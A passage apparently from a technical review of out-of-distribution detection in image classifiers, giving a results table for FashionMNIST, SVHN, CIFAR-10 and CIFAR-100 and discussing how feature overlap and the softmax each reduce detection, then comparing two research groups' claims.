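| FashionMNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |

On average, overlap caused a drop of 0.074 and the softmax a drop of 0.042, but the softmax caused the larger drop on the two simplest datasets. The split also depends on the density model, since any unfamiliar input that a better model would have detected counts as overlap. Overlap almost vanished in networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five other datasets, including satellite images, flowers and pets. But those datasets have little in common, so this was an easy test.

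Pearce and colleagues limit their defence to unrelated datasets whose familiar classes are rarely ambiguous, and they make no claim about calibration or deliberately altered images. Li and colleagues' worst cases mostly fall outside those limits. The two groups largely agree that feature overlap is the main cause of failure with varied photographs.
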